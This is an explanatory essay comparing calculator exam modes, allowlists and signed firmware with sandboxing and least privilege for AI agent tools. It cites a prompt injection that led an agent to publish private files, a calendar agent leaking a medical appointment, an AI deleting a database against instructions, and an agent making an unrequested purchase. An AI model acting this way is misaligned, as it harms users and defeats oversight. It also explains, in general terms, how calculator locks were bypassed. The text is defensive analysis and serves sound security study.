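# Exam calculators as a model for sandboxing AI tool use

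## Exam calculators, AI agents and the argument from one to the other

A programmable graphing calculator is a small computer that plots functions, stores text and data, runs programs its owner has written or downloaded, and can exchange files with another calculator or a laptop. Exam authorities in Britain, France and the United States nevertheless let candidates use these calculators in mathematics exams. They usually require that, during the exam, the calculator has no wireless connection, gives no access to stored notes and runs only code the authority has approved.

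An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It can look up a record, edit a file or send an email, read the result and then take another step. People who deploy agents want the model to have a tool's help without everything else the tool might allow. Exam boards have a similar problem with students and calculators, and they seem to have solved it by removing permissions from the calculator and checking that they were gone. According to one argument, AI developers can do the same, because a third party can verify a tool with few permissions but cannot verify a system built to do everything. That argument has several parts, and one can be wrong even if the others are right.

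### A calculator in the exam room

In the French baccalauréat, the national school-leaving exam, candidates arrive with their calculators' exam mode off. Exam mode is a setting that blocks stored data and chosen functions for the length of an exam and shows that it is on, in France with a blinking light on the calculator's top edge. Académie de Strasbourg's *Dossier candidat*, a regional education authority's booklet for its 2026 candidates, describes the procedure. The invigilator first checks that no calculator is blinking. If the paper allows calculators, the invigilator tells everyone to switch exam mode on, which on one Texas Instruments model means pressing three keys at once, and then checks that every light is blinking. Some models block whatever the candidates had stored in memory, and others erase it. A candidate whose light was already blinking at the first check has to restart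 exam mode while the invigilator watches.

The invigilator's second walk along the rows is an audit, a third party's check of whether a restriction is in place. The invigilator checks one light per desk and does not need to understand the software behind it.

JCQ (2025), the joint council of the main British exam boards, bans any calculator that can communicate with other machines or the internet during the exam, or that gives access to stored text, formulae, dictionaries or databanks. These rules stop candidates from bringing in or receiving help. College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test in the United States, also tries to stop information from getting out. Under its *SAT Calculator Policy*, it cancels the scores of anyone who uses a calculator to share information or to take questions from the room. Not every exam is so strict about stored material. College Board's *AP Exams Calculator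 Policy*, which governs its subject exams for high-school students, doesn't require candidates to clear their calculators' memories.

The two College Board policies also differ in form. The AP calculus exams use an allowlist, which permits only approved models of graphing calculator. For the SAT, College Board publishes a blocklist of prohibited models and features, and permits any calculator the list doesn't cover.

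### An agent with three tools

Engineers used the word "agent" loosely for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Simon Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results.

The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how that text leads to actions. The developer declares which operations exist and what inputs each one takes. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names one of those operations and fills in its inputs. Other software, usually the developer's own program, carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either makes another call or finishes. Because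 this software runs the operations, whoever writes it decides what a request can do.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this sort that resolves calendar conflicts. It has one tool for listing events, one for changing an event and one for sending an email. A user enters an appointment for noon the next day, for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent flags a meeting with Bob at the same time and offers to move it to three o'clock. The user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues about the change reveals what the appointment is for. This happens even though nobody attacks the agent and it uses only its three tools.

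An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, in which injected text led an agent to read private files and publish their contents in a public code change. This was exfiltration, or sending data to someone who should not have it. Prompt injection has no close counterpart in the exam room, because students would not mistake the numbers and graphs on a calculator for instructions.

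The calendar tools are narrow, whereas a general-purpose tool can run arbitrary code or reach open-ended services. The standard example is a command shell, which can start any other program on the machine; a web browser is another. Developers often put a shell inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what code inside it can read, change or contact. According to the *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a sandbox usually closes off the file system and the network. Exam mode places similar limits on any programs a calculator can still run.

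### Capability and skill

A student's performance in an exam depends on what the student knows and what the calculator allows. Similarly, what an AI agent can do depends on both the model and its tools. Writers on AI often use "capability" to mean what the model can do. For instance, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". The word has a different meaning in computer security. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as values in a program that regulate access to effects and resources, such as a file handle that lets code write to one particular file.

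The argument about calculators depends on the security sense of "capability", which is a permission to cause an effect or receive information through an interface, such as opening a network connection. Skill is what a person or model can work out or do with the capabilities they have.

Exam mode removes a capability, such as retrieving the quadratic formula from the calculator's memory, but doesn't affect a skill, such as knowing the formula by heart. Similarly, a model may be able to write a script that deletes a folder, but if none of its tools can run scripts, the script has no effect unless a person copies it out and runs it.

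A model that has been told not to do something can still do it unless the capability is withheld. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how one AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code, and how OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Both systems were capable of these actions, and only instructions or training were there to prevent them.

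Exam boards and AI developers also restrict tools for different reasons. College Board bars calculators that do symbolic algebra from the SAT because they would distort its measurement of the mathematical abilities it wants to test. A developer who denies an agent network access mostly wants the agent's skill to matter less, since no agent, however skilled, can open a connection that does not exist.

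### The argument in six premises

The argument from calculators to AI tools runs as follows.

1. Exam calculators keep a stated property: during the exam no outside help enters through them and no exam content leaves.
2. They keep it because the exam rules withhold the capabilities that would break it, such as the wireless link and the stored files.
3. A third party can check that those capabilities are absent.
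4. The check is possible because the calculator's interface is small.
5. Developers can restrict AI tools in the same way.
6. Nobody can check a general-purpose system in this way.

The first conclusion is that a third party can verify that an AI tool interface with few capabilities keeps a stated property. The second is that general-purpose systems cannot be verified in this way, so a developer who restricts a tool gains an assurance that no amount of testing would supply for an agent with a shell and a browser.

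Verification means showing that a stated property holds in every possible case, whereas testing shows it only for the cases tried. The invigilator who walks round the room does neither, and establishes only that exam mode is on. Somebody must have checked before the exam that exam mode blocks everything it should. Premise 3 therefore supports the first conclusion only if there is also some reason to think that the restriction works. An argument that moves directly from "a third party can audit it" to "a third party can verify it" leaves out this step.

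The second conclusion also has a gap, because premise 6 does not follow from premise 4. A calculator may be easy to check because its interface is small, but a large interface might still be checkable by another method.

### Who corresponds to whom

| In the exam | In the AI system | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Model | Chooses what to ask for and uses the answers |
| Calculator | Tool | Carries out requests and returns results |
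| Exam mode | Sandbox or permission settings | Withholds capabilities |
| Invigilator | Monitoring of tool calls | Watches for breaches while the work goes on |
| Exam board | Whoever writes the policy | Decides what to withhold |
| Calculator maker | Whoever builds the software that runs tool calls | Makes the restriction work |

Exam boards restrict the calculator and let candidates use it freely. They don't try to prove that a candidate is honest or doesn't know some trick. Candidates may bring any skill they like, and the purpose of the exam is to find out how much they have.

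Odersky and colleagues treat models the same way. In their safety scheme, they class the cloud-hosted model that drives the agent as untrusted and allow for the possibility that it is "a fully cooperating attacker". The trusted part, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, consists of a compiler, a code library, the runtime that executes checked programs and, optionally, a local model for handling secret material. A calculator's trusted part is the internal software that enforces exam mode and switches on the light. Schools mostly rely on the manufacturer's assurances about this software. JCQ's *FAQs* refer them to the manufacturer's website to find out whether a given exam mode satisfies the rules.

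The analogy is also looser because students can cheat without using a calculator. The Strasbourg booklet lists cheat sheets, phones and connected watches among the means of fraud, and the calculator check covers none of them. A model can affect the world only through its tool calls and the text it returns, so the AI case is easier in this one respect.

An exam also divides the roles among separate parties. A board writes the rules, a manufacturer builds exam mode, and staff in the room enforce the rules. ACT (2026), which runs another American admissions test, makes its testing staff responsible for spotting prohibited calculators and dismissing anyone who uses one. An AI company may do all of these jobs itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the product responsible for isolating an agent, and that can be the company that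 made the model. In that case, the third party in premise 3 is missing unless someone brings one in.

### What evidence bears on which premise

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about exam rooms, so the relevant evidence includes what the rules prohibit, how exam mode enforces those rules, and how candidates have got round them. JCQ already warns schools about web-enabled calculators that look the same as ordinary ones. Exams on locked-down laptops are also relevant, because a laptop is a general-purpose machine that someone has tried to restrict to a single use.

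The evidence relevant to premise 4 is mostly theoretical and concerns what anyone can prove about a program or a set of access rights. Covert channels, which pass information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing, are also relevant. Under the definition in NIST's *covert channel*, the two parties break the security policy without exceeding their access rights, so an inspector who looked only at permissions would find nothing wrong. Exams have a similar problem with calculators that have oversized displays. College Board seats students who use them at the back of the room because neighbours might read the screen.

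Premise 5 depends on how much "in the same way" has to cover. Relevant working examples include calculator tools built for language models, permission policies that a machine can check, and AI products that ship without network access. Security engineers call the underlying principle least privilege, which means granting only the permissions that a job needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which an agent needs least privilege: which tools are visible, whether the current step requires the tool, what inputs the tool receives, how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to any sub-agent. Exam mode works mainly at the first level, by making a function available or unavailable. The calendar agent failed at the third level, because it needed its email tool and the harm came from what it wrote in the email.

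Exam mode also differs from the permissions that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for, which change as the agent's task changes. Exam mode stays fixed, on some models for 12 or 24 hours, and a fixed setting is easier to inspect than one that changes with every step.

Premise 6 draws on security research and on incidents with agents that had shells, browsers or wide access to files. Most of the research supports a weaker claim than the premise. Doshi and colleagues call general-purpose agents difficult to secure because their scope is so wide that it is hard to specify safe behaviour precisely, and a verifier needs a stated property to check. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points to agents that choose their tools while running, combine several systems and read untrusted material. It also cites a count of tens of thousands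 of tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through one common protocol. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that fine-grained permissions remain uncommon and gives the example of IronClaw, an agent system with four coarse permissions.

All of that makes checking hard, but premise 6 holds that it is impossible. The scheme that Odersky and colleagues built tests that claim. Their agent writes its own programs, which is about as general as tool use gets, and a compiler rejects any program that uses an undeclared capability before it runs. They claim guarantees for all inputs, which they get by restricting the language the agent writes in. How far this weakens premise 6 depends on whether such an agent still counts as general-purpose.

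## How exam calculators are restricted and checked

Exam authorities usually place several restrictions on a calculator at once, some far easier to check in the exam room than others. An invigilator can see a cable on a desk but not whether a calculator's memory is empty. In the Netherlands, Examenblad's *Hulpmiddelen havo en vwo 2028*, the official list of aids for the two school tracks that lead to higher education, makes exam mode compulsory on graphing calculators. French invigilators also rely on exam mode, and the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale et de la Jeunesse's *Consignes pour la mise en œuvre de la calculatrice avec mode examen* sets out their routine. In the United States, the School District of Philadelphia (2026) has staff clear each calculator's memory by hand, while the College Board leaves part of the work to candidates.

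| Restriction | How someone checks it | Who checks | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wireless link | Reads the model name and compares it with a list | The proctor in AP exams, before the start | Altered hardware, or a web-enabled model in an ordinary-looking case |
| Infrared port covered or out of range | Looks for tape, or at the space between calculators | SAT candidates apply the tape; AP proctors keep calculators apart | Tape that comes off, or a short exchange while the proctor looks elsewhere |
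| No cable, plug-in module or memory card | Looks at the desk and the card slot | The invigilator | Files that the candidate copied across beforehand |
| Memory blocked or erased | Reads the exam-mode light, or clears the memory personally | French invigilators read the light; Philadelphia proctors clear the memory | A fault in exam mode, or files that the clearing spared |
| Documents and algebra programs removed | Looks through the stored files | SAT candidates, who have to delete them | A file with an innocent name |
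| Symbolic algebra missing or disabled | Reads the model name, or the exam-mode light | Candidates and exam staff | A program that adds the function back |

The most direct of these checks is for the proctor to clear each calculator's memory by hand. The School District of Philadelphia does not let students do this themselves. The proctor clears the memory before each session, leaving only factory-installed programs, and again afterwards, which also removes any questions students have typed in. This takes time at every desk, and students lose any programs they haven't backed up.

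College Board restricts calculator memory much less on AP exams. It permits built-in formulas and physical constants, and lets owners of some Hewlett-Packard and Casio models use memory cards. Since candidates don't have to clear anything, an AP calculus candidate may carry notes into the room inside the calculator. Candidates may not carry questions out the same way, but only the threat of a cancelled score stops them. So premise 1, that no outside help enters and no exam content leaves through the calculator, is not true of exam calculators in general. College Board is stricter in some subjects. The AP economics exams already exclude handheld calculators that can store data, and Biology and Environmental Science will exclude them starting in 2027.

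### What the French light shows

The French rules for school exams go back to a circular of 1 October 2015. Its stated aim is to treat candidates equally in their access to calculator memory. Académie de Clermont-Ferrand's *Note relative à l'utilisation de la calculatrice durant les épreuves d'examens* lists what exam mode has to do on a programmable calculator that has a graphing screen or can store text:

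- It blocks access to the memory temporarily, or erases the memory for good.
- It blocks all data transmission, whether by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or any other remote link.
- It flashes a light on the calculator's top edge to show that it is on.
- It stays on for the whole exam. To leave it, the user has to connect the calculator by cable to a computer or another calculator.

A calculator that can neither run programs nor store text needs no exam mode. In its 2015 note, the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale referred readers to its exams office for the technical specification behind these conditions. The ministry applied the circular only from the 2020 exams (Académie d'Orléans-Tours, *Calculatrice aux examens*, 2022), so manufacturers and families had several years to adapt.

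Entering exam mode takes only a few key presses, so a whole room can do it just before the papers go out. Because the light is on the top edge, the invigilator can check it from a few steps away without touching the calculator or looking at its screen.

The light shows that exam mode is on, but not when the candidate switched it on. Someone who entered exam mode at home could have typed in notes afterwards, and the light would still flash. This is presumably why candidates whose lights are already flashing have to restart exam mode. The light flashes both before and after the restart, so the invigilator has to watch the candidate do it. This procedure is harder with the HP Prime, a Hewlett-Packard graphing calculator, because its owner cannot restart exam mode without first using a cable to leave it, according to the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale et de la Jeunesse.

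A calculator's light may also flash when the wrong restrictions are on. The HP Prime has a second, customisable exam mode that does not meet the French rules. An invigilator can recognise it because more than one light comes on, according to Académie d'Orléans-Tours. On Texas Instruments' TI-Nspire models, exam mode comes with extra restrictions that French candidates should turn off as they enter it, according to Académie de Strasbourg's *Sortie du mode examen et compléments d'information*. According to the same document, exam mode permanently erases programs on TI-82 and TI-83 models with an operating system older than version 5.2. Candidates who haven't updated their calculators can therefore lose programs that others get back after the exam.

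Exam mode must stay on throughout the exam, but this depends on candidates not having a cable to link their calculators. Université Lyon 1's *Mode Examen TI 83 Premium CE* describes the normal way to leave exam mode, which is to link two calculators, set one to receive and send it a list of numbers from the other. If both are in exam mode, both can leave it this way. Two candidates sitting close to each other could do the same during the exam, and on models that only block stored files, the files would become available again. The lights would stop flashing, but an invigilator would notice only by continuing to check after the start.

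### The agriculture ministry's exception

French agricultural schools hold their exams under a different ministry, the Ministère de l'Agriculture. Its *Note de service DGER/SDPFE/2026-270* (2026) defines a calculator as a self-contained electronic device with no telecommunication function, whose essential purpose is to do mathematical or financial calculations, draw graphs, do statistical work or process mathematical data in tables or diagrams. The ministry had already used this definition in 2019.

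The definition requires a calculator to lack a certain capability and to serve a certain purpose. A phone with a calculator app fails the first requirement, whatever its owner intends to use it for. Read strictly, the definition also makes part of exam mode redundant, because a device with Wi-Fi would not count as a calculator, so exam mode would have no Wi-Fi to block.

The ministry lists the same four conditions for exam mode as the school exams do, but tells candidates not to switch it on. It allows any use of the memory on a calculator that meets these conditions and tells staff not to treat such use as fraud. A candidate who activates exam mode by mistake must work in that mode until the end of the exam, unless they have brought a second calculator. The ministry has changed these rules more than once. In 2016, the Ministère de l'Agriculture had candidates activate exam mode when instructed,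 and the 2019 rules allowed calculators with memory without mentioning exam mode.

With exam mode off, the remaining protections are the lack of a telecommunication function and a set of prohibitions. Candidates may not use plug-in modules or cables of any length, swap calculators, or exchange information through a calculator's transmission functions. These measures are meant to block outside help during the exam, but they let candidates consult material they stored beforehand. The education ministry treats consulting stored material as attempted fraud. An invigilator who works for both ministries has to interpret the same flashing light in opposite ways, because its meaning depends on which property the exam rules are supposed to protect.

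### Dutch approval of software versions

The Dutch rules for 2028 require exam mode to block the calculator's memory and any function that would make a skill in the syllabus unnecessary. An invigilator must be able to check at any moment, without disturbing the candidate, that the calculator is in the correct Dutch exam mode. Repeating this check during the exam would catch two candidates who had used a cable to take their calculators out of exam mode.

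Specifying the Dutch mode matters because one calculator may have modes for several countries. *Een examenstand die makkelijk te (de)activeren is*, a leaflet from the manufacturer NumWorks, explains that in Dutch mode the calculator's light flashes orange and the screen shows "NL" at the top. In French mode the light flashes red, according to NumWorks' *Un mode examen facile à activer et désactiver*. An invigilator who knows the colours can distinguish the two modes from a distance.

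The Dutch authorities also check the firmware, the software built into the calculator. The College voor Toetsen en Examens (CvTE), the national exams board, approves exam modes on particular firmware versions, and Examenblad publishes those versions by its March update. This deals with the problem in the Strasbourg document that calculators of the same model behave differently when one has older software. However, the flashing light does not show the version number, so somebody has to look it up on each calculator.

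The list of permitted calculators is less precise than the list of approved firmware. It includes NumWorks calculators with model number N0110 "or higher", which would allow future models that CvTE has not seen. The firmware requirement closes much of that gap, because a new model would still need approved firmware.

Schools have different rules for activating exam mode. De Nieuwste School's *regels School Examens voor leerlingen* (2026) requires pupils to arrive with exam mode off and activate it only when the invigilator tells them to, as in France. Canisius' *Exameninfoboekje vmbo-t / havo / vwo* (2026), a booklet for the national exams, makes candidates responsible for blocking the memory before the exam begins. A Canisius pupil could therefore arrive with the light already flashing, and an invigilator could not tell from the light alone whether the pupil had typed in notes after activating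 exam mode. NumWorks advises repeating the activation steps in such cases.

### Different verdicts on the same calculator

Some calculators contain a computer algebra system (CAS), which works with letters as well as numbers. It can turn x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1), or give the solution of an equation as √2 where an ordinary calculator would give 1.414. College Board approves one such calculator, the TI-Nspire CX II-T CAS, for AP exams and lets candidates use the algebra system. For the SAT, it bans every Texas Instruments model with "CAS" in its name. The Dutch list for 2028 permits this TI-Nspire model in mathematics exams, provided that exam mode blocks whatever would replace a required skill. College Board also allows the HP Prime for AP exams and bans it for the SAT, and the Dutch list accepts its G2 version.

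All three decisions can be right, because the exams measure different things. College Board says the distortion that keeps CAS out of the SAT is not a problem in AP exams. AP calculus also has calculator-free parts, so it can still test algebra by hand. Dutch physics candidates may consult an approved reference book but may use only a simple calculator. Examenblad classes equation solving, stored scientific constants and built-in formulas as going beyond that calculator's basic operations. AP Physics candidates, however, may use a graphing calculator with built-in constants and formulas.

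Examenblad applies the same principle to digital aids for candidates who need extra support. Whoever decides on an aid has to consider whether it would replace knowledge or skills that candidates are expected to have for that exam. The same calculator, with the same software, can therefore be suitable for one exam but not for another.

The ban on computer algebra systems (CAS) is therefore poor evidence for the argument about sandboxing AI tools, because doing symbolic algebra on a calculator doesn't bring in outside help during the exam or send anything out. The restrictions on wireless links, cables and stored files are more relevant because they limit where information can come from and where it can go.

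Exam authorities can also set questions that a calculator's extra functions don't help with, so that nobody needs to check that those functions are missing. In June 2001, long before exam mode, the French education ministry answered a written question from the member of parliament Aschieri (2000) by saying that its rules required exam setters to write papers that gave no advantage to owners of very advanced models. It added that a calculator costing about 45 euros was enough for the baccalauréat.

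### Lists of what is allowed and lists of what is banned

College Board uses an allowlist for AP calculus and a blocklist for the SAT, so a graphing calculator it has never considered is barred from AP calculus but allowed on the SAT if it has no prohibited feature. College Board used to keep a list of graphing calculators permitted for the SAT but no longer does.

Blocklists go out of date when products change. As computer algebra systems (CAS) spread through the calculator market, College Board's descriptions of certain prohibited features became inadequate, so it clarified its SAT rules. It now gives candidates three signs of a prohibited calculator: "CAS" in the model name, the ability to manipulate algebraic expressions, and exact symbolic answers to equations. The last two apply to any model, including new ones, but someone has to test the calculator to find them.

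An allowlist has the opposite problem, because it excludes harmless products until someone adds them. College Board added four calculators between its 2024–25 and 2026–27 lists: Casio's FX-CG-100, Texas Instruments' TI-84 Evo and TI-84 Evo-T, and the Zero ZGC4. Before a model was added, students could not use it on the AP Calculus exam, however ordinary its functions.

A calculator on an allowlist can still have many capabilities. The AP list includes models with CAS, text storage and infrared ports. Two infrared calculators can exchange data if they are close together and aligned, so proctors have to keep them apart. The list also approves whole series of calculators without specifying a software version, which makes it coarser than the Dutch system. However, it is easy to enforce, because proctors only have to compare the name on a calculator with the names on the list. For the SAT, candidates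 and staff may have to work out what an unfamiliar calculator does.

College Board combines the two methods. Its AP policy also has a blocklist, which bans wireless links, cameras, typewriter-style keyboards and other features. There is no approved list of non-graphing scientific calculators, so proctors rely on the blocklist alone for those.

### Hardware, software locks and sanctions

Each of these restrictions relies on missing hardware, a software lock, or a procedure backed by a penalty. The restrictions differ greatly in how much assurance they offer.

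Leaving out hardware gives the strongest assurance. If a calculator contains no radio, no key sequence or stored program can make it transmit by radio, however skilled the candidate is. This reasoning covers every possible case without anyone having to test the sequences, so it has the form of a verification, but only for radio. The calculator may still have an infrared port or a cable socket. The reasoning also depends on the radio really being missing, which exam staff infer from the model name without opening the case. College Board's tape over the infrared port is meant to give similar assurance for a calculator that has the hardware, but a candidate can peel the tape off.

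A software lock such as exam mode leaves the hardware and often the data in place, and the calculator's own software blocks access to them. Verifying the lock would require showing that no key sequence, program or file transfer can reach the blocked data while the exam-mode light is flashing. The published French and Dutch rules do not require manufacturers to show this. In TI-Planet's *FAQ Mode Examen*, a set of answers from Texas Instruments, the company simply states that its four models with exam mode comply with the French regulations. The light adds little independent evidence because the calculator's software also controls it, so it might keep flashing even if altered or faulty software stopped blocking the memory.

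Exam authorities use procedures with penalties to address cheating that hardware and software don't prevent. French invigilators report incidents to the head of the school, and staff open a file on any candidate who consults personal data during the exam. These measures, like College Board's cancelled scores, deter cheating, but they work only when somebody notices. They don't remove any capability, and neither did the instructions that failed to stop an AI system from deleting a database. It is less clear what penalty would deter a model than a student, who has a score to lose.

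The software lock also depends on supervision. Exam mode on a TI-83 Premium CE holds only while invigilators keep cables out of the room, and a light that was already flashing proves little unless somebody watches the calculator restart. Even a perfect exam mode would give candidates and schools no more assurance than the supervision around it. Preventing wireless communication takes much less supervision if the calculator has no wireless link, because candidates cannot add one with a cable or a few key presses.

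Premise 3, that a third party can check that the forbidden capabilities are absent, therefore holds better for some capabilities than for others. An invigilator can see that there is no cable on the desk and no card in the slot, but has to rely on the model name to know that the calculator has no radio, and on the manufacturer's software to block its memory. The closest thing to an independent examination of that software is approval by CvTE, which does not make calculators and approves exact firmware versions. The Dutch rules do not say how CvTE decides. It may run a long series of tests or examine the code, but schools receive only a list of approved versions and have to rely on CvTE's judgment that exam mode works on them.

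## Loaded programs and locked-down computers in exams

A programmable calculator is a general computer with very little memory. The TI-83 Plus has a 6-megahertz processor, 24 kilobytes of main memory and 160 kilobytes of flash storage, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Texas Instruments, Calculator Hackers Don’t Add Up* (2009). Within those limits, it can run almost anything its owner manages to load. Exam mode is also a program, and it can block stored notes only while no other program takes control of the hardware. How well it works therefore depends on the rule for which code may run and how well the calculator enforces it.

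### Interpreted and native programs

Programs in Python or in TI-BASIC, a simple language that Texas Instruments builds into its calculators, run through an interpreter. This second program reads each line and carries out the operation that line names, such as adding two numbers or plotting a point. If the interpreter has no operation for switching on the exam light, a TI-BASIC program cannot switch it on.

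Native programs consist of machine code, the processor's own instructions. Programmers write them in assembly language (ASM), which specifies those instructions one by one, or in C, which a compiler translates into machine code. Unless something restrains it, a native program can read and change any part of the memory and directly operate the light, the screen and the cable socket, whereas an interpreted program can do only what its interpreter allows.

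Clearing a calculator's memory, the simplest check in the exam room, removes TI-BASIC programs, as Cemetech, a website for calculator hobbyists, explained in 2020. However, one of the site's users mentioned programs that fake a memory clear, and thought they had stayed obscure only because hobbyists discouraged them. In Philadelphia, where proctors clear each calculator by hand, such a program could leave a candidate's notes in place while the proctor believed they were gone.

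An interpreter confines programs only if it has no faults that let them escape. Hobbyists ran machine code on Texas Instruments calculators before the company officially supported it, according to Lionel Debroux, a calculator enthusiast whose article Xavier (2020) posted as *TI removes access to assembly programs on the TI-83 Premium CE*.

### How signed firmware works

Manufacturers use digital signatures to control which firmware a device will run. The general method, which Nordic Semiconductor teaches to developers who use its chips, works like this:

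1. The manufacturer generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and computes a public key from it.
2. It builds the public key into the bootloader, the first code that runs when the device starts.
3. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each version of the firmware.
4. The bootloader uses the public key to check the signature against the firmware.
5. If they match, the bootloader runs the firmware. Otherwise it refuses.

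Texas Instruments signed its firmware with a scheme called RSA. In outline, an RSA public key contains an exponent e and a number n, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. The private key is another exponent, d. If h is a short number computed from the firmware, the signature is s = h^d mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The device accepts the firmware if s^e mod n equals h. Anyone who factors n into p and q can work out d and then sign any firmware. Factoring becomes harder as n gets longer, so a longer n makes signatures harder to forge.

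A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the firmware. It doesn't show that the firmware blocks a candidate's notes.

### Texas Instruments' keys in 2009

Texas Instruments chose values of n only 512 bits long, or about 155 decimal digits. On 30 July 2009, a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, posted the factors of the n that protected the TI-83 Plus operating system. Michael (2009), in *TI-83 Plus OS Signing Key Cracked*, reported the news the next day. Moody said in the comments that the job took about 73 days of computation but very little effort: "mostly I just watched the numbers go up". It reportedly needed only one computer. Lloyd (2009), in *512 bit RSA key used for TI 83+ auth cracked*, thought this might be the first time anyone had publicly factored a 512-bit number to break a system in use.

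Volunteers then pooled their computers to attack the remaining keys. By 13 September they had factored the signing keys for every upgradeable Texas Instruments model outside the Nspire series, according to *All TI Signing Keys Factored* (Astrid, 2009).

The company responded with letters citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts ways of bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. One letter went to Tom Cross, a security researcher who told IEEE Spectrum that his blog had only linked to a forum discussion, not printed the key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took up the hobbyists' case and called the threats baseless. Schneier (2009), in *Texas Instruments Signing Keys Broken*, blamed the short keys and considered the letters too late, since the keys were already public.

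A longer key would have protected new models, but calculators that people already owned had the old public key in their boot code and would presumably have kept accepting anything signed with the matching private key. A TI-83 Plus with a hobbyist's operating system looked the same as any other TI-83 Plus, so a proctor who checked its name against a list of approved models would not have detected the different software. The hobbyists whom IEEE Spectrum interviewed wanted better performance and the freedom to experiment, but a candidate could have used the same keys to install a system that kept notes through a memory clear.

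### The removal of native programs in 2020

On 20 May 2020, Texas Instruments released version 5.5.1 of the operating system for the TI-83 Premium CE, its French counterpart to the TI-84 Plus CE. Calculators with the new version could no longer run native programs, and owners could not downgrade. Version 5.6 brought the same change to the TI-84 Plus CE that autumn. TI-BASIC programs still worked, as did Python on models that supported it.

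Texas Instruments' download page, *TI-84 Plus CE OS and Apps Bundle*, describes the update as "strengthening product security" and helping students concentrate on their subjects. *TI-84 Plus CE-T OS and Apps Bundle* says the aim is to "prioritize learning and minimize security risks". Cemetech's contacts at the company said that testing organisations and teachers had pressed for the change. Peter Balyta, who ran the education business, later told Cemetech that the company had acted out of an abundance of caution.

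Many users thought the security reason was a pretext. Debroux suspected that the company was reacting to a popular video in which a teacher showed a flaw in exam mode, and TechSpot's *Texas Instruments borked programming support for its calculators and hobbyists are mad* reported a similar account. Texas Instruments had fixed that flaw in 2018, two years before the video appeared. A Cemetech user said the calculator in the video was running an outdated version. If so, removing native programs did not address the flaw in the video, because anyone who hadn't installed the 2018 fix could just as easily ignore the 2020 update. A list of approved firmware versions, like the Dutch one, addresses outdated firmware more directly.

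Debroux also predicted that the change would make exams less secure. Hobbyists had been able to run the programs they wanted for over two decades, so they had little reason to attack the company's locks. Without that access, some would look for faults, and students might then use those faults in exams. Cemetech promised to keep its ban on exploits and cheating programs, but could not speak for other sites. Other users regretted that students could no longer move on from TI-BASIC to C on the calculator they already had. Some proposed a separate developer edition that looked different enough for exam staff to recognise.

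The company's argument and Debroux's prediction can both be right, because the first is about what a program can access and the second is about what people will want to do. While native programs could run, exam mode had to withstand code with the same hardware access it had, and nobody could examine every such program in advance. Once native programs could no longer run, an assessor had to examine only the operating system and its interpreters, which are the same on every calculator with a given version. That is a much smaller job, but the company doesn't mention in either of its statements an independent assessor who has done it.

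### NumWorks and the exam light

NumWorks began with an open design, publishing its calculator's circuit diagrams, operating system source code and files for the plastic parts. LWN, a site that covers free software, noted in 2017 that owners could install an operating system over USB by a standard method. That September, daney (2017), a reader commenting in *The NumWorks graphing calculator*, asked whether a calculator could be certified for exams if its owner could add functions that other candidates didn't have.

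Users of NumWorks calculators wrote their own operating system, Omega, which added a periodic table and a different notation for entering calculations, according to Consumer Reports' *Meet NumWorks, the Modern Graphing Calculator*. NumWorks founder Romain Goyet told the magazine that exam boards' demands varied by country. European boards wanted exam mode to have a flashing light and did not want unofficial software to work with it. Another board wanted the reset button to restore the factory settings.

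NumWorks met these demands in June 2021 with version 16 of its software. Solé (2021), in *Secure software for exams*, set out the changes, which owners cannot undo:

- The calculator always keeps a copy of the official software, and the reset button on the back restores it.
- Unofficial operating systems cannot switch on the exam light, and a message on the screen identifies them as unofficial.
- Owners may add applications to the official software, but the light is unavailable until those applications are gone. When the owner enters exam mode, the calculator restarts and deletes them.
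- The licence no longer allows anyone to redistribute the software.

Hobbyists have documented how the calculator enforces the second rule. Nwagyu's *Boot process* explains that the bootloader checks a signature and then loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full access to the hardware. The kernel then loads the rest of the system, which lacks full access. According to Nwagyu's *Kernel*, owners can replace everything outside the kernel with their own version, but the kernel then disables the light. Nwagyu's *Slots* explains that if someone activates exam mode from unofficial software, the calculator restarts into the official copy.

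NumWorks therefore doesn't need to inspect anyone's program. It withholds one capability from unofficial software, control of the light that invigilators check. This resembles a sandbox more closely than anything Texas Instruments did. Unofficial software can do whatever else its author likes, but as long as the bootloader and kernel work, it can't imitate exam mode, so a flashing light shows that the official software is running.

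The light is less reliable on older NumWorks calculators. Users can install Upsilon, the successor to Omega, on calculators with a software version below 16. On unlocked calculators with a user-made bootloader, nothing checks signatures and all software has full access to the hardware. North Carolina's exam mode excludes old software because it needs version 22.2.0 or later, according to NumWorks' *NC Exam Mode*.

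Hobbyists later found ways around some of the locks on both Texas Instruments and NumWorks calculators, and the manufacturers patched the flaws. NumWorks published its kernel's source code, including the code that controls when the light may flash, up to version 18.2.2 but has since stopped. An exam board that wanted to examine the current code would have to ask NumWorks for it.

### Calculator apps in kiosk mode

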